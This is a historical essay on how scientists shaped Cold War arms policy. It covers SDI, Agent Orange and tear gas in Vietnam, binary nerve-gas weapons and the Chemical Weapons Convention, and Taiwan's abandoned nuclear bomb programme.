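Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that SDI was unlikely ever to protect the whole country but would set off a major expansion of the arms race. The new idea was to hit missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before they could release warheads and decoys. Because satellites in low orbit circle the earth, only a few would be above the Soviet launch sites at any moment, and the defender would have to buy many times that number. Soviet engineers could also build missiles that burned out sooner. The Union of Concerned Scientists, to which the four authors belonged, first estimated that a laser defence would need 2,400 satellites,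 then had to cut the figure to 800 and later to about 300, an error that SDI's supporters emphasized.

The exchange ratio entered official policy in February 1985, when Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the missiles needed to overcome it. Nitze had supported Safeguard in 1969, so the critics had not simply won him over. But his second condition was the test that they had calculated SDI would fail.

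### The Soviet committee's advice

Soviet leaders had already considered weapons like these. Around 1980 Velikhov took part in a Central Committee review of a Soviet proposal for interceptors in orbit. The reviewers rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues think the experience prepared him for the argument over SDI (*An appreciation*, 2025).

In the spring of 1983 Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, with Sagdeev as his deputy and later his successor. The Soviet scientists tried to persuade Washington, through American colleagues, that missile defence was a mistake. Von Hippel, who was one of those colleagues and would have had reason to claim more, judged the direct effect on the American debate negligible.

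The committee had more success at home. In its studies, it advised the Soviet Union not to copy SDI and to prepare cheap ways of defeating it, such as more warheads, decoys and weapons that could attack the satellites, which it called an "asymmetric response". When the committee published the analysis in 1986, Soviet citizens wrote to demand that the authorities prosecute its members for giving away military secrets.

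Velikhov had direct access to Gorbachev. They had known each other since their student days, according to von Hippel and colleagues, and Velikhov went with him to London in 1984, a few months before Gorbachev became general secretary. Gorbachev then announced that the Soviet Union would answer SDI asymmetrically. Von Hippel credits the committee with helping to persuade him, and says the announcement weakened the American argument that the Russians would otherwise deploy a space defence first. Velikhov probably influenced the decision, but the advice also suited Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons, and the 1980 review had already reached a similar conclusion.

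### Sakharov and the package

Gorbachev's advisers had shown that he need not fear SDI, but he kept bargaining as if he did. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons. But Gorbachev would accept no cuts unless SDI was confined to the laboratory, and Reagan refused that condition.

In December Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return from Gorky, where the authorities had exiled him for condemning the invasion of Afghanistan. At a forum in Moscow on 14–16 February 1987, Sakharov argued for abandoning the package. He said SDI would be a "Maginot line in space", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. An enemy could destroy its satellites before starting a nuclear attack, he argued, and cruise missiles would fly beneath it.

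Sakharov then answered the strongest argument for the package. If the Soviet Union cut its missiles while the Americans remained free to deploy, a defence that was useless against the present force might be good enough against a smaller one. He thought deployment unlikely, because SDI would lose support in Congress once disarmament had begun. If he was wrong, the Soviet Union could halt the cuts, build mobile missiles and weapons against satellites, and be no worse off than if it had kept the package. He judged that this would cost about the same as continuing the existing arms race. He also wanted both countries to cut missiles in silos first, because multiple warheads had made them tempting targets in a first strike. Rathjens and Ruina had tried to prevent this danger in 1969.

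On 28 February, two weeks after Sakharov spoke at the forum, Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the package, and he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing them that December. The timing suggests that Sakharov may have influenced the decision. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Velikhov and Sagdeev had been giving Gorbachev the same advice as Sakharov, and that Sakharov's public argument, which met no effective rebuttal, helped to persuade the Politburo. Sakharov, however, wrote that Velikhov and his colleague Andrei Kokoshin had argued at length against some of his ideas at the forum. They may have defended the official position in public while questioning it in private. Pravda reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his criticism of the package.

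On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political allies, also recommended in a memorandum to him that he untie the package, partly because doing so would put pressure on Reagan. Medium-range missiles were the easiest part to separate, since SDI had little to do with them. Gorbachev kept the link between SDI and long-range missiles, the one Sakharov had attacked most directly, until September 1989.

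### What the Soviet Union went on building

The Soviet Union kept working on defences despite the advice to answer Star Wars cheaply. In July 1985 the government approved a large research programme that included weapons in space. On 15 May 1987, three months after Sakharov's speech, a new heavy rocket launched a mock-up of an orbiting laser station, but a guidance fault sent the mock-up into the Pacific. The defence industry had lobbied for these projects, and Velikhov's committee did not control their budgets.

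The Soviet Union was also building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required such early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outward, because one in the interior could help to guide interceptors. Velikhov let American members of Congress, scientists and reporters visit the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987, a year after he let American seismologists set up stations near the Soviet test site. In 1988 the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* still told American negotiators to seek the removal of this radar and another at Gomel. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty, and began to dismantle it in 1990.

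## Herbicides, nerve gas and the chemical weapons ban, 1965–1997

When Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969 and toxins early the next year, he kept the army's nerve gas and mustard gas, which the United States did not bind itself to give up until 1997. The Joint Chiefs had never relied much on germ weapons, but they believed that nerve gas worked and that only the threat of retaliation would stop the Soviet Union from using it.

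Chemical weapons also had organised defenders. Bridger notes that Meselson blamed the Senate's failure to ratify the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s on lobbying by the Army Chemical Corps, the American Legion, the American Chemical Society and parts of the chemical industry. By the late 1960s American forces were using chemicals every day in Vietnam, so a broad promise to give up chemical weapons would have amounted to condemning the army's own operations.

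### Galston and the defoliants

From 1962 to 1971 American aircraft sprayed herbicides over South Vietnam to strip the forests that hid enemy troops and to kill crops that might feed them. The spraying covered about 26,000 square kilometres, or 15 per cent of the country. The most common mixture, Agent Orange, contained two chemicals that kill plants by mimicking their hormones and disrupting their growth. In November 1961 Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Kennedy, told him that destroying crops needed his approval because it was "a kind of chemical warfare". Kennedy hesitated for almost a year before allowing it.

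Arthur Galston, a botanist at Yale University, had a personal reason to object to herbicide spraying. As a graduate student he had studied the flowering of soybeans, and according to Chou's *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, this work led others to develop Agent Orange. In December 1965 he read in the New York Times that American planes were spraying about 20,000 acres a month and killing rice. He wrote a resolution for the American Society of Plant Physiologists, but its executive committee would not present it. He then sent President Johnson a letter signed by about a dozen scientists. A State Department official replied that the chemicals were harmless and that crops were destroyed only in remote areas, after a warning.

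Galston and his colleagues turned to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society with over 100,000 members. E. W. Pfeiffer, a zoologist at the University of Montana, had asked it in June 1966 to study the use of chemicals in Vietnam. For three and a half years, the association asked others to conduct the study. John Foster, by then the Pentagon's head of research, assured it that qualified scientists expected no seriously adverse consequences. When the association asked for evidence, he cited a consensus of fifty to seventy people and admitted there was no hard data.

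Foster commissioned a review of published research, and the review found no evidence of lasting damage, as Time's *Defoliating Viet Nam* reported. But the reviewers had not been allowed to investigate in Vietnam, and a National Academy of Sciences panel pointed out that few published studies dealt with repeated, heavy spraying.

### The field study of 1970

In December 1969 the AAAS set aside $50,000 for a Herbicide Assessment Commission and asked Meselson to organise it. Joel Primack and von Hippel describe its work in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Meselson hired Arthur Westing, a forest ecologist, as director. They sent a list of possible topics to more than 200 scientists, and in June 1970 they met 23 specialists for five days to plan the research. In August and September Meselson and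 Westing spent five weeks in South Vietnam with John Constable, a Harvard surgeon, and Robert Cook, a graduate student in biology.

The Pentagon refused to tell Meselson's team where and when it had sprayed herbicide. Meselson obtained a letter of introduction from the South Vietnamese prime minister's office, and the South Vietnamese army then offered to order American helicopters for him. The American command soon provided helicopters itself, with pilots under orders to fly wherever he directed. The team photographed sprayed and unsprayed forest from the air. They also interviewed sixty farmers and village officials, collected samples of plants, fish, human hair and breast milk, and froze the samples for analysis at home. Meselson took a Chemical Corps officer on many flights so that the army would know the basis for his conclusions.

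The damage was clearest in the mangroves, trees that grow in salt water along the coast. Aircraft had sprayed about half of them, and in places sprayed years earlier only dead trunks remained. They had also sprayed about a fifth of the mature hardwood forest, and a third of that area more than once. The commission found some evidence that stillbirths had increased in rural areas, but thought the disruption of the war might explain the increase and asked for more research. In 1974, in a study ordered by Congress, the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the mangroves would need about 100 years to grow back.

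Meselson and Constable found evidence that challenged the army's reasons for spraying crops. In August they flew over the Song Re valley in Quang Ngai province, days after aircraft had sprayed about 1,000 acres of it. Officers told them that the rice there fed enemy soldiers. After returning to America, the two men checked the officers' four reasons for this claim against their photographs, army maps and Pentagon publications. The AAAS Herbicide Assessment Commission (1970) sent the results to Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, on 12 November.

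| The army's reason | What Meselson and Constable found |
| --- | --- |
| Few people lived in the valley | The map showed more than 900 dwellings, enough for about 5,000 people |
| The fields had expanded in recent years | Field boundaries matched those on a map last revised in 1965 |
| The fields produced more than the inhabitants needed | There was about one hectare for each dwelling, just enough for a family |
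| Local people did not build terraces, so enemy units must have | The Hre, the local people, had long grown rice on terraces |

Meselson later obtained the army's own figure of 17,000 for the valley's civilian population. The letter also warned that the crops officials planned to destroy in two provinces that year could feed 50,000 to 70,000 people. The highland peoples of those provinces, who farmed most of the target areas, numbered just under 70,000.

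### Why the spraying stopped

A laboratory study led to the end of nearly all large-scale defoliation before the commission left for Vietnam. In October 1969 Meselson and two colleagues showed Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, an unreleased report that 2,4,5-T, one of the two chemicals in Agent Orange, caused birth defects in mice and rats. By Meselson's account, DuBridge telephoned David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, while his visitors were still in the room, and the two officials agreed to restrict the chemical. Dow Chemical, one of the manufacturers, blamed the defects on an impurity called dioxin, but further tests found that a purer version of 2,4,5-T still harmed mice. In April 1970 Packard stopped the use of Agent Orange in Vietnam.

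Crop destruction continued with another herbicide. In September 1970 General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, told Meselson privately and in crude terms that he thought the herbicide programme worthless and that Washington was keeping it going. In November, the month of the commission's letter, Bunker and Abrams ordered a review. On 9 December they told Washington they had decided to phase out crop destruction. A few days later Meselson described his findings to Kissinger. On 26 December, as the AAAS opened the meeting at which the commission presented its photographs, the White House announced an "orderly, yet rapid" end to the herbicide operations. The last crop mission flew on 7 January 1971.

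The commission probably gave Bunker and Abrams a reason to do what Abrams already wanted. Studies for the government in 1967 and 1968 had also concluded that crop destruction mostly hurt civilians, and the spraying had continued. In 1970 the commission had new evidence and was about to publish it, and Abrams, the commander in the field, agreed with the commission.

### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

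Soldiers valued tear gas more than herbicides. The United States had supplied it to the South Vietnamese since 1962. When reporters revealed this in March 1965, officials said the gas spared civilians whom the enemy was using as shields. By early 1970 American forces were using about 100 tons a month of CS, a powerful tear gas.

Scientists objected mainly because of what might follow. Slater had told Kissinger after the Academy's meeting of July 1969 that both sides in Vietnam now carried gas masks almost routinely, which made it easier for either to turn to lethal gas. He wrote that in a later war American troops might suffer more than their enemies because they were usually more concentrated.

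The Geneva Protocol bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" without mentioning tear gas, and Nixon wanted the Senate to ratify it without giving up the tear gas CS. Kissinger planned to meet Meselson in February 1970, and his aide Guhin prepared a briefing that anticipated Meselson's objections. Guhin expected Meselson to say that "no gas" was a simple rule and that no equally clear standard could replace it. Meselson might also ask why the Viet Cong had not acquired tear gas if it was so useful. He could cite an army report that high concentrations of CS caused second-degree burns in tropical conditions, and a RAND Corporation study that found American troops rarely used it to spare civilians and mostly used it in attacks or to keep the enemy out of an area.

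Guhin gave Kissinger no answer to these points, only suggestions for managing the Senate. He suggested that Kissinger explain that the government would state its understanding that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, without a formal reservation. Kissinger could then ask Meselson whether senators would accept a resolution urging the government to seek a uniform interpretation, which each side could read as it liked. Guhin added that Britain had just declared CS lawful, reversing its 1930 position, and that Japan would ratify on terms similar to the Americans'. The White House valued Meselson's judgement of what critics would accept, but it was not reconsidering the use of tear gas.

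Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate that August, but the Foreign Relations Committee would not approve it on his terms. The dispute lasted until late 1974, after American troops had left Vietnam. President Gerald Ford kept the government's legal interpretation but promised, as national policy, not to use herbicides first in war except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also limited the first use of tear gas to defensive situations in which it would save lives, such as rescuing pilots. The Senate approved the Protocol without dissent, and Ford ratified it in January 1975.

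The United States reserved the right to retaliate with gas, but not with germs. Meselson and Robinson (1980) noted in *Chemical Warfare and Chemical Disarmament* that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China had also reserved a right to retaliate. For these countries, the Geneva Protocol was only a promise not to use gas first.

### How a binary shell works

The American army had made no nerve gas since 1969. In the mid-1970s it asked Congress for money to build a new kind of weapon called a binary. An ordinary nerve gas shell is full of nerve gas when it leaves the factory. A binary shell holds two canisters of less poisonous chemicals, with thin discs between them. Soldiers store one canister separately and insert it shortly before firing. The shock of firing bursts the discs, the spinning of the shell mixes the liquids, and they react to form nerve gas in flight. The Pentagon also wanted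 a binary bomb called Bigeye.

Binaries would be safer for the soldiers who guarded them and for people living near the depots. Supporters also argued that the existing weapons were decaying. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, a paper by a conservative research group that campaigned for binaries, put the usable share of the American stockpile at about 10 per cent and the Soviet stockpile at ten times the size of the American one. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Reagan's officials believed new production would push Moscow toward a ban.

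Meselson thought the main use of gas was to make an enemy fight in protective clothing, and that the old weapons were enough for that. He told The Harvard Crimson in 1980 that the country had more than enough nerve gas for this purpose (*Chemical Warfare Makes a Comeback*). Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, also testified that the deterrent was credible.

Some of the criticism came from people who had built such weapons. Saul Hormats, a former director of development at the army's chemical laboratory, predicted that without open-air testing 20 to 30 per cent of the shells and half of the Bigeye bombs would fail. A senator quoted him in a 1982 speech in the Congressional Record and recalled the army's claim that binary shells would weigh 40 per cent less than the old ones. They would weigh more, because the army had forgotten to count fuses and shipping containers.

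Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist on chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, was more worried about other countries. He argued that American work on binary weapons would attract smaller and poorer states to them, since a country with a chemical industry could make the ingredients. The Spectator (1973) repeated the argument. America's allies were also uneasy, because the likely battlefield was in Europe. *The Return of Chemical Warfare* quotes a resolution in which NATO parliamentarians complained that nobody had formally consulted the allies and warned of a strong public reaction.

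### Votes in Congress

These arguments divided Congress almost evenly. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and newspapers of the time record how narrow the margins were.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | Senate | Begin work on a binary plant | Passed, 52–38 |
| May 1982 | Senate | Buy protective equipment instead of binaries | Failed, 45–49 |
| July 1983 | Senate | Pay for binary shells and bombs | Passed on the Vice-President's casting vote |
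| November 1983 | Senate | Keep that money in the budget | Passed on his casting vote, after a 46–46 tie |
| May 1985 | Senate | Promote an international ban on binaries | Failed, 46–50 |
| August 1986 | House | Delay buying binaries until October 1987 | Passed, 210–209 |

In July 1983, Vice-President George Bush secured $130 million for nerve gas weapons in the Senate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas*. The House had refused the money the month before and prevailed that year, but it gave way in 1985. By then Iraq was using gas against Iran, a commission appointed by Reagan had recommended binary weapons, and Congress had coupled the new weapons with an order to destroy the old ones. Members could therefore vote for binary weapons as a smaller and safer replacement.

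Meselson had also lost some of his access. In *Comments by Matthew Meselson to study group May 21*, from about 1986, he said he was no longer a government consultant. He could still testify and write articles, but the Joint Chiefs and the president asked Congress for the weapons year after year. In December 1987 the army began assembling binary shells at Pine Bluff Arsenal, where it had once made germ weapons. The House had rejected the first request in 1974, and the critics had delayed production for thirteen years.

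### Yellow rain

Reagan's officials had another reason to distrust Moscow. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons in Laos and Cambodia. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whose men had fought on the American side, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people vomit, bleed and die. American laboratories reported finding trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds, in samples from the area. If this was true, the Soviet Union had helped to violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins, and there was little point in negotiating another treaty.

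The accusation stalled talks on a chemical ban, according to the Pugwash Newsletter (1982). Most participants at a Pugwash meeting that year thought the published evidence was far too weak, and the Soviet government called the accusation an excuse for American rearmament.

Meselson and several colleagues, including Thomas Seeley, a biologist who studied bees, examined yellow spots from the supposed attacks. They found mostly pollen grains, many of them hollow, as if digested. In 1983 they proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large numbers to defecate. The next year they watched this happen in Thailand and were caught in one of the showers. British and American army laboratories failed to find the toxins in other samples, and American investigators who questioned refugees again found that some were repeating what others had told them.

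The government's defenders replied that bee droppings could not explain the deaths. American analysts had also reported trichothecenes in the blood and urine of alleged victims and on a Soviet gas mask from Afghanistan. The US government never withdrew the charge. In 2007, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records and concluded that the testimony was consistent with some kind of chemical attack.

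The case that the yellow spots came from bees is strong, and the laboratory evidence for toxins is weak because other laboratories could not reproduce it. This does not rule out attacks with some other poison. Meselson was wrong in a similar dispute in the same years, when he accepted the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. His work on yellow rain persuaded many scientists, but it did not change the administration's position or stop Congress from approving binary weapons.

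### Bush and the treaty

Bush, who had twice saved the binary programme, did more than any scientist to end it. In Geneva in April 1984, he presented an American draft treaty that would let inspectors visit almost any suspicious site at short notice. Moscow seemed certain to refuse, but Gorbachev accepted the principle in 1987. The Americans then began to worry about foreigners visiting their own secret sites.

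During the 1988 election campaign Bush said he wanted to be remembered for banning chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which urged the Senate to reject the treaty, acknowledged that he "came to office determined to ban chemical weapons". In June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 Bush promised that once a worldwide treaty took effect the United States would not use gas even in retaliation. He also dropped the US demand to keep a small reserve until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined.

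By then the army had less reason to object. The Warsaw Pact, which had justified the weapons, was dissolving, and American forces had just defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any themselves. Meselson was still arguing, in *The Myth of Chemical Superweapons*, that gas achieved little against protected troops. The generals accepted a ban only after the president wanted one and the Pact was dissolving.

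### Designing the inspections

Scientists had more influence on how the treaty would work. The chemical industry had changed sides since the 1920s, and the American Chemical Society had endorsed the Geneva Protocol in 1970. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson traced the change to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which had damaged the industry's reputation. Companies wanted to be seen as opponents of chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont each released staff to help the negotiators, while making sure the treaty would not seriously harm the industry.

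The diplomats needed this help because they had to decide what an inspector could see, ask for and take away from a working factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it, and international inspectors visit to check the declarations. A member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site in another member state. The host may cover sensitive equipment, but it must then find another way to show that it is complying.

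Some 130 countries signed the convention in January 1993. In September 1996 Clinton's officials withdrew the treaty from a Senate vote after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, publicly opposed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Shelves Vote on Chemical Arms*. Dole changed his mind the following spring. Chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before it came into force. The convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows the police to use it. Meselson had proposed much the same distinction to Kissinger in November 1969.

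Destroying the old weapons took far longer than Congress had planned in 1985. The army had about 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents, and people living near several depots fought its plans to burn them. The army destroyed the last weapon in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

### Why biological inspections failed

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said that inspectors would not catch a determined cheater, and that visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and US biological defence programs.

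Meselson, who had joined the American delegation for one of the meetings, put much of the blame on PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' association. He told Statecraft that it had opposed visits without asking the companies. Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, had told him over lunch that he would welcome them, because a drug's price depends on research and clinical trials, and an inspector in the factory would learn little worth stealing. Meselson was recalling a single conversation long afterwards, and its date is doubtful, because he placed it after the American withdrawal but Vagelos had retired in 1994.

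Even with the companies' support, biological weapons inspectors would have had a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors. Germ weapons are far easier to hide than nerve gas, which an army needs by the ton and which is made in plants that leave chemical traces. Meselson himself feared that a protocol with obvious gaps could do harm by showing how easy it was to cheat.

He saw some value in a treaty without inspectors. A former Soviet negotiator had told him that when a committee discusses making a forbidden weapon, someone from the foreign ministry can always ask what will happen if other countries find out. The risk of discovery did not stop the Soviet leadership from building Biopreparat.

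## Taiwan's bomb programme, from an adviser in 1967 to an informant in 1988

From the mid-1960s to 1988, Taiwan's government worked in secret toward a nuclear bomb. Discovery was especially dangerous because Taiwan depended for its defence on the United States, the country most likely to find out. Wu Ta-you, a physicist, advised Taiwan's ruler against the military's plan in 1967. Chang Hsien-yi, a nuclear engineer in the programme, reported on it to the CIA in the 1980s.

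### The military's plan

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had ruled only Taiwan since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, and a treaty bound the United States to defend the island. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) explains that China's first atomic test, in October 1964, made that protection less certain, since the Americans might hesitate to fight a country that could answer with nuclear weapons. Chiang then reportedly approved a move from research to active development (Thinking Taiwan, *Taiwan's Nuclear History*). The work went to the Chungshan Institute, a research centre under the Ministry of Defence.

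The institute proposed that the German company Siemens design and build three plants. The first was a reactor using heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. This kind of reactor can run on natural uranium and turns some of it into plutonium. The second plant would make the heavy water, in case no country would sell it. The third would chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing.

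Siemens estimated the cost at $120 million. The ministry asked for $12 million a year for twelve years, or $144 million, when Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves were a few dozen million dollars.

### Wu's review

Wu gave his account in May 1988, after a newspaper printed his old report without his permission. Chiang had summoned him from the United States in the early summer of 1967 to direct a science committee attached to Taiwan's National Security Council. Wu (1988) recalls in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* that the leaders sent him the proposal without written comments because it was so technical. Some officials disliked the plan but kept quiet because they didn't know what Chiang wanted.

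American records suggest that Chiang wanted it very much. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) describes a report that Hsu Cho-yun, a Taiwanese history professor, gave the American embassy in June 1966. Hsu said that Chiang was the prime mover and had insisted on the project although the vice minister of defence, General Tang Jun-po, had called it "impractical". Wu remembered Tang as the head of the institute that proposed the plan. Both accounts can be true if Tang was carrying out an order he had argued against, but Hsu's information was second-hand.

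In his report of July 1967, Wu argued that the budget was based mostly on the manufacturer's figures and was probably too low. The plan also needed thousands of scientists and engineers. The ministry meant to train operators in the suppliers' factories and send about 100 students abroad each year. Wu thought this would teach people to run the plants but not to develop nuclear technology themselves, which he compared to learning to fly an aircraft but not to design one. A plutonium plant would also make other countries suspect that Taiwan was building a weapon, especially as the Chungshan Institute was working on rockets. Taiwan had no uranium and depended on those countries for it.

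He recommended building only the reactor and accepting the terms of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He also said that a civilian committee should take over from the Ministry of Defence, and that Taiwan could return to the other two plants after a three-year effort to improve its science.

Wu was therefore advising delay. He did not say in his report to Chiang that Taiwan should never have a bomb. His direct arguments against one are in a note he added for publication in 1988, where he wrote that Taiwan was too small to absorb a nuclear attack and strike back, that a bomb would tempt China to attack first, and that Taiwan had no missile to carry one. The note probably records what Wu thought in 1967, because it treats an Indian bomb as still years away and India tested a nuclear device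 in 1974.

It is less clear what Wu told Chiang about the Americans. Burr credits Wu with convincing Chiang that the plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. Wu wrote in 1988 that he had known Washington would stop the plan, but his report mentions the United States only as a possible seller of heavy water, so he must have given any such warning some other way. But Washington had decided that March not to block the Siemens sale as long as the contract included IAEA inspections, although its embassy in Taipei didn't believe the reactor was for peaceful research. The State Department had a copy of the Siemens agreement, which covered only the reactor. A plutonium plant would probably have met more resistance.

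Before a security meeting on 12 August, the secretary general of the National Security Council told Wu that he, Chiang and Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, had read the report and accepted every suggestion. The Siemens deal fell through.

### A research reactor

Chiang followed Wu's advice to start with a reactor, which a bomb programme also needed first. In 1969 the government ordered a 40-megawatt heavy water reactor from Canada for the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), officially for peaceful research. A reactor of the same model supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 test. On the last day of 1967, Chiang had told Wu that Taiwan would spend about $30 million a year on science and technology, half of it on nuclear energy. That was $3 million a year more than the ministry had asked for, though Wu never learned whether the government spent it.

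Civilian control seems to have been nominal. The reactor started up in 1973, and that year the American embassy learned that the government considered it "a military secret" and that an admiral from the Chungshan Institute was in charge. Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's civilian Atomic Energy Council, told the State Department that he first heard of a plan to buy a separation plant when American officials asked him about it. Cheng had a reason to distance himself from the plan, but the admiral's position makes his story believable.

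The CIA estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and the United States focused its pressure on that step. It refused to sell Taiwan a separation plant in 1969, and Taiwan tried and failed to buy one from France. Taiwan built a small separation laboratory, the "hot lab", which Cheng said would yield about 300 grams of plutonium a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents the repeated protests that followed.

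| Date | What worried American officials | What Taiwan agreed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–February 1973 | A contract with the German firm UHDE for a separation plant | Cancel the purchase |
| September 1976 | Evidence of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | End all work related to reprocessing |
| March–April 1977 | An exit from the reactor's fuel pond that IAEA inspectors had not been monitoring, and research better suited to explosives than to electricity | Shut down the reactor and the hot lab, and redirect INER's research |
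| September 1978 | Research on enriching uranium with lasers | Do no enrichment research and develop no nuclear weapons |

Only a few months after the 1976 promise, INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. After the 1977 inspections, the reactor stayed shut for months, and only a few INER officials knew that the official explanation, "routine maintenance", was a cover story. The Americans let the reactor restart once Taiwan accepted conditions on its fuel and research.

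The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) contains a letter in which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned Chiang Ching-kuo, by then Taiwan's president, that another doubtful case would make Washington consider ending nuclear exports. Taiwan was waiting for an American export licence for new power reactors, and the United States was the main supplier of enriched uranium for its existing ones. Chiang complained that the Americans treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and then gave the assurances.

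Historical accounts of Wu's influence conflict. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credited him with helping to stop the 1967 plan. The institute's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a later history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, says that he tried unsuccessfully to slow the programme. He did stop a purchase, and probably delayed the military by several years. But the military still wanted a bomb, and Wu wrote that his one regret was that his words had "no impact" on what followed. Staff at the Chungshan Institute had been calling him a national traitor since 1968.

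### Chang Hsien-yi and the CIA

Chang joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain in 1967, the year of Wu's report, and the military later sent him to study in the United States. He told CNN that everyone who went knew they were there to learn skills for making weapons (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*). He earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at the University of Tennessee, returned in 1977 and led work at INER on computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions. He became INER's deputy director.

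In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to become able to make nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The military did not expect to hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that. The island was too small for a full test, which would also have revealed the programme, so the designers relied on simulation and high-explosive tests. Chang's oral history describes small warheads that fighter jets would carry inside spare fuel tanks, according to Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*.

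Plutonium was accumulating in the reactor's used fuel. In March 1986 the American diplomat Negroponte (1986) noted in *Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel* that the reactor was discharging 180 used fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. Taiwan had agreed in 1982 to send all the used fuel to the United States, but it was also secretly building another plant to separate plutonium.

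The CIA had first telephoned Chang in 1969 or 1970, when he was a student. The caller pretended to be a businessman and invited him to lunch, but Chang declined. By the account he gave Cheung, the agency tried again in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test and made him an informant in 1984. For four years he met a case officer in safe houses around Taipei, answered questions and photographed documents.

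Chang's wife and children left for Japan on 8 January 1988, believing they were going on holiday. He flew to the United States the next day on a false passport. Chiang Ching-kuo died four days later, and Lee Teng-hui succeeded him. Farley writes that American officials feared Taiwan's investigators could identify Chang because his information was so specific. The Institute for Science and International Security emphasises the succession, because Reagan's officials thought General Hau might seize power after Chiang's death and order the weapons built. Both could have been reasons to get Chang out of Taiwan that week.

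Washington then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor and dismantle the separation work. American visitors found that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. In March, the New York Times revealed that Taiwan had shut the reactor and stopped building a secret plutonium plant, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) repeated the report. About fifty trucks filled the plant with concrete, using most of the island's output for the day. American cables from May and June, listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), deal with shipping the heavy water to the United States.

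Albright told Cheung that Chang gave the United States evidence Taiwan couldn't deny, but Chang has claimed less. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he says the Americans "had all the evidence" and needed him to corroborate it. He says he took no documents when he left, though, according to the Los Angeles Times, Taipei newspapers reported in March 1988 that he might have fled with blueprints. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Chang was not yet a spy in the 1970s, when American officials forced Taiwan to retreat four times. They would probably have intervened again without him, but his help let them act at once, while a new president was still establishing himself.

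### Traitor or protector

Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest, which expired in 2000, but he has never gone back. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from a party that officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that Chang's betrayal "cannot be forgiven". Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies in Taiwan, also calls him a traitor and thinks the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. A Taipei Times (2021) commentary partly blames his defection for Taiwan's lack of a nuclear deterrent. Farley adds that a bomb might have reduced the chance of war and that ending the programme kept Taiwan dependent on Washington.

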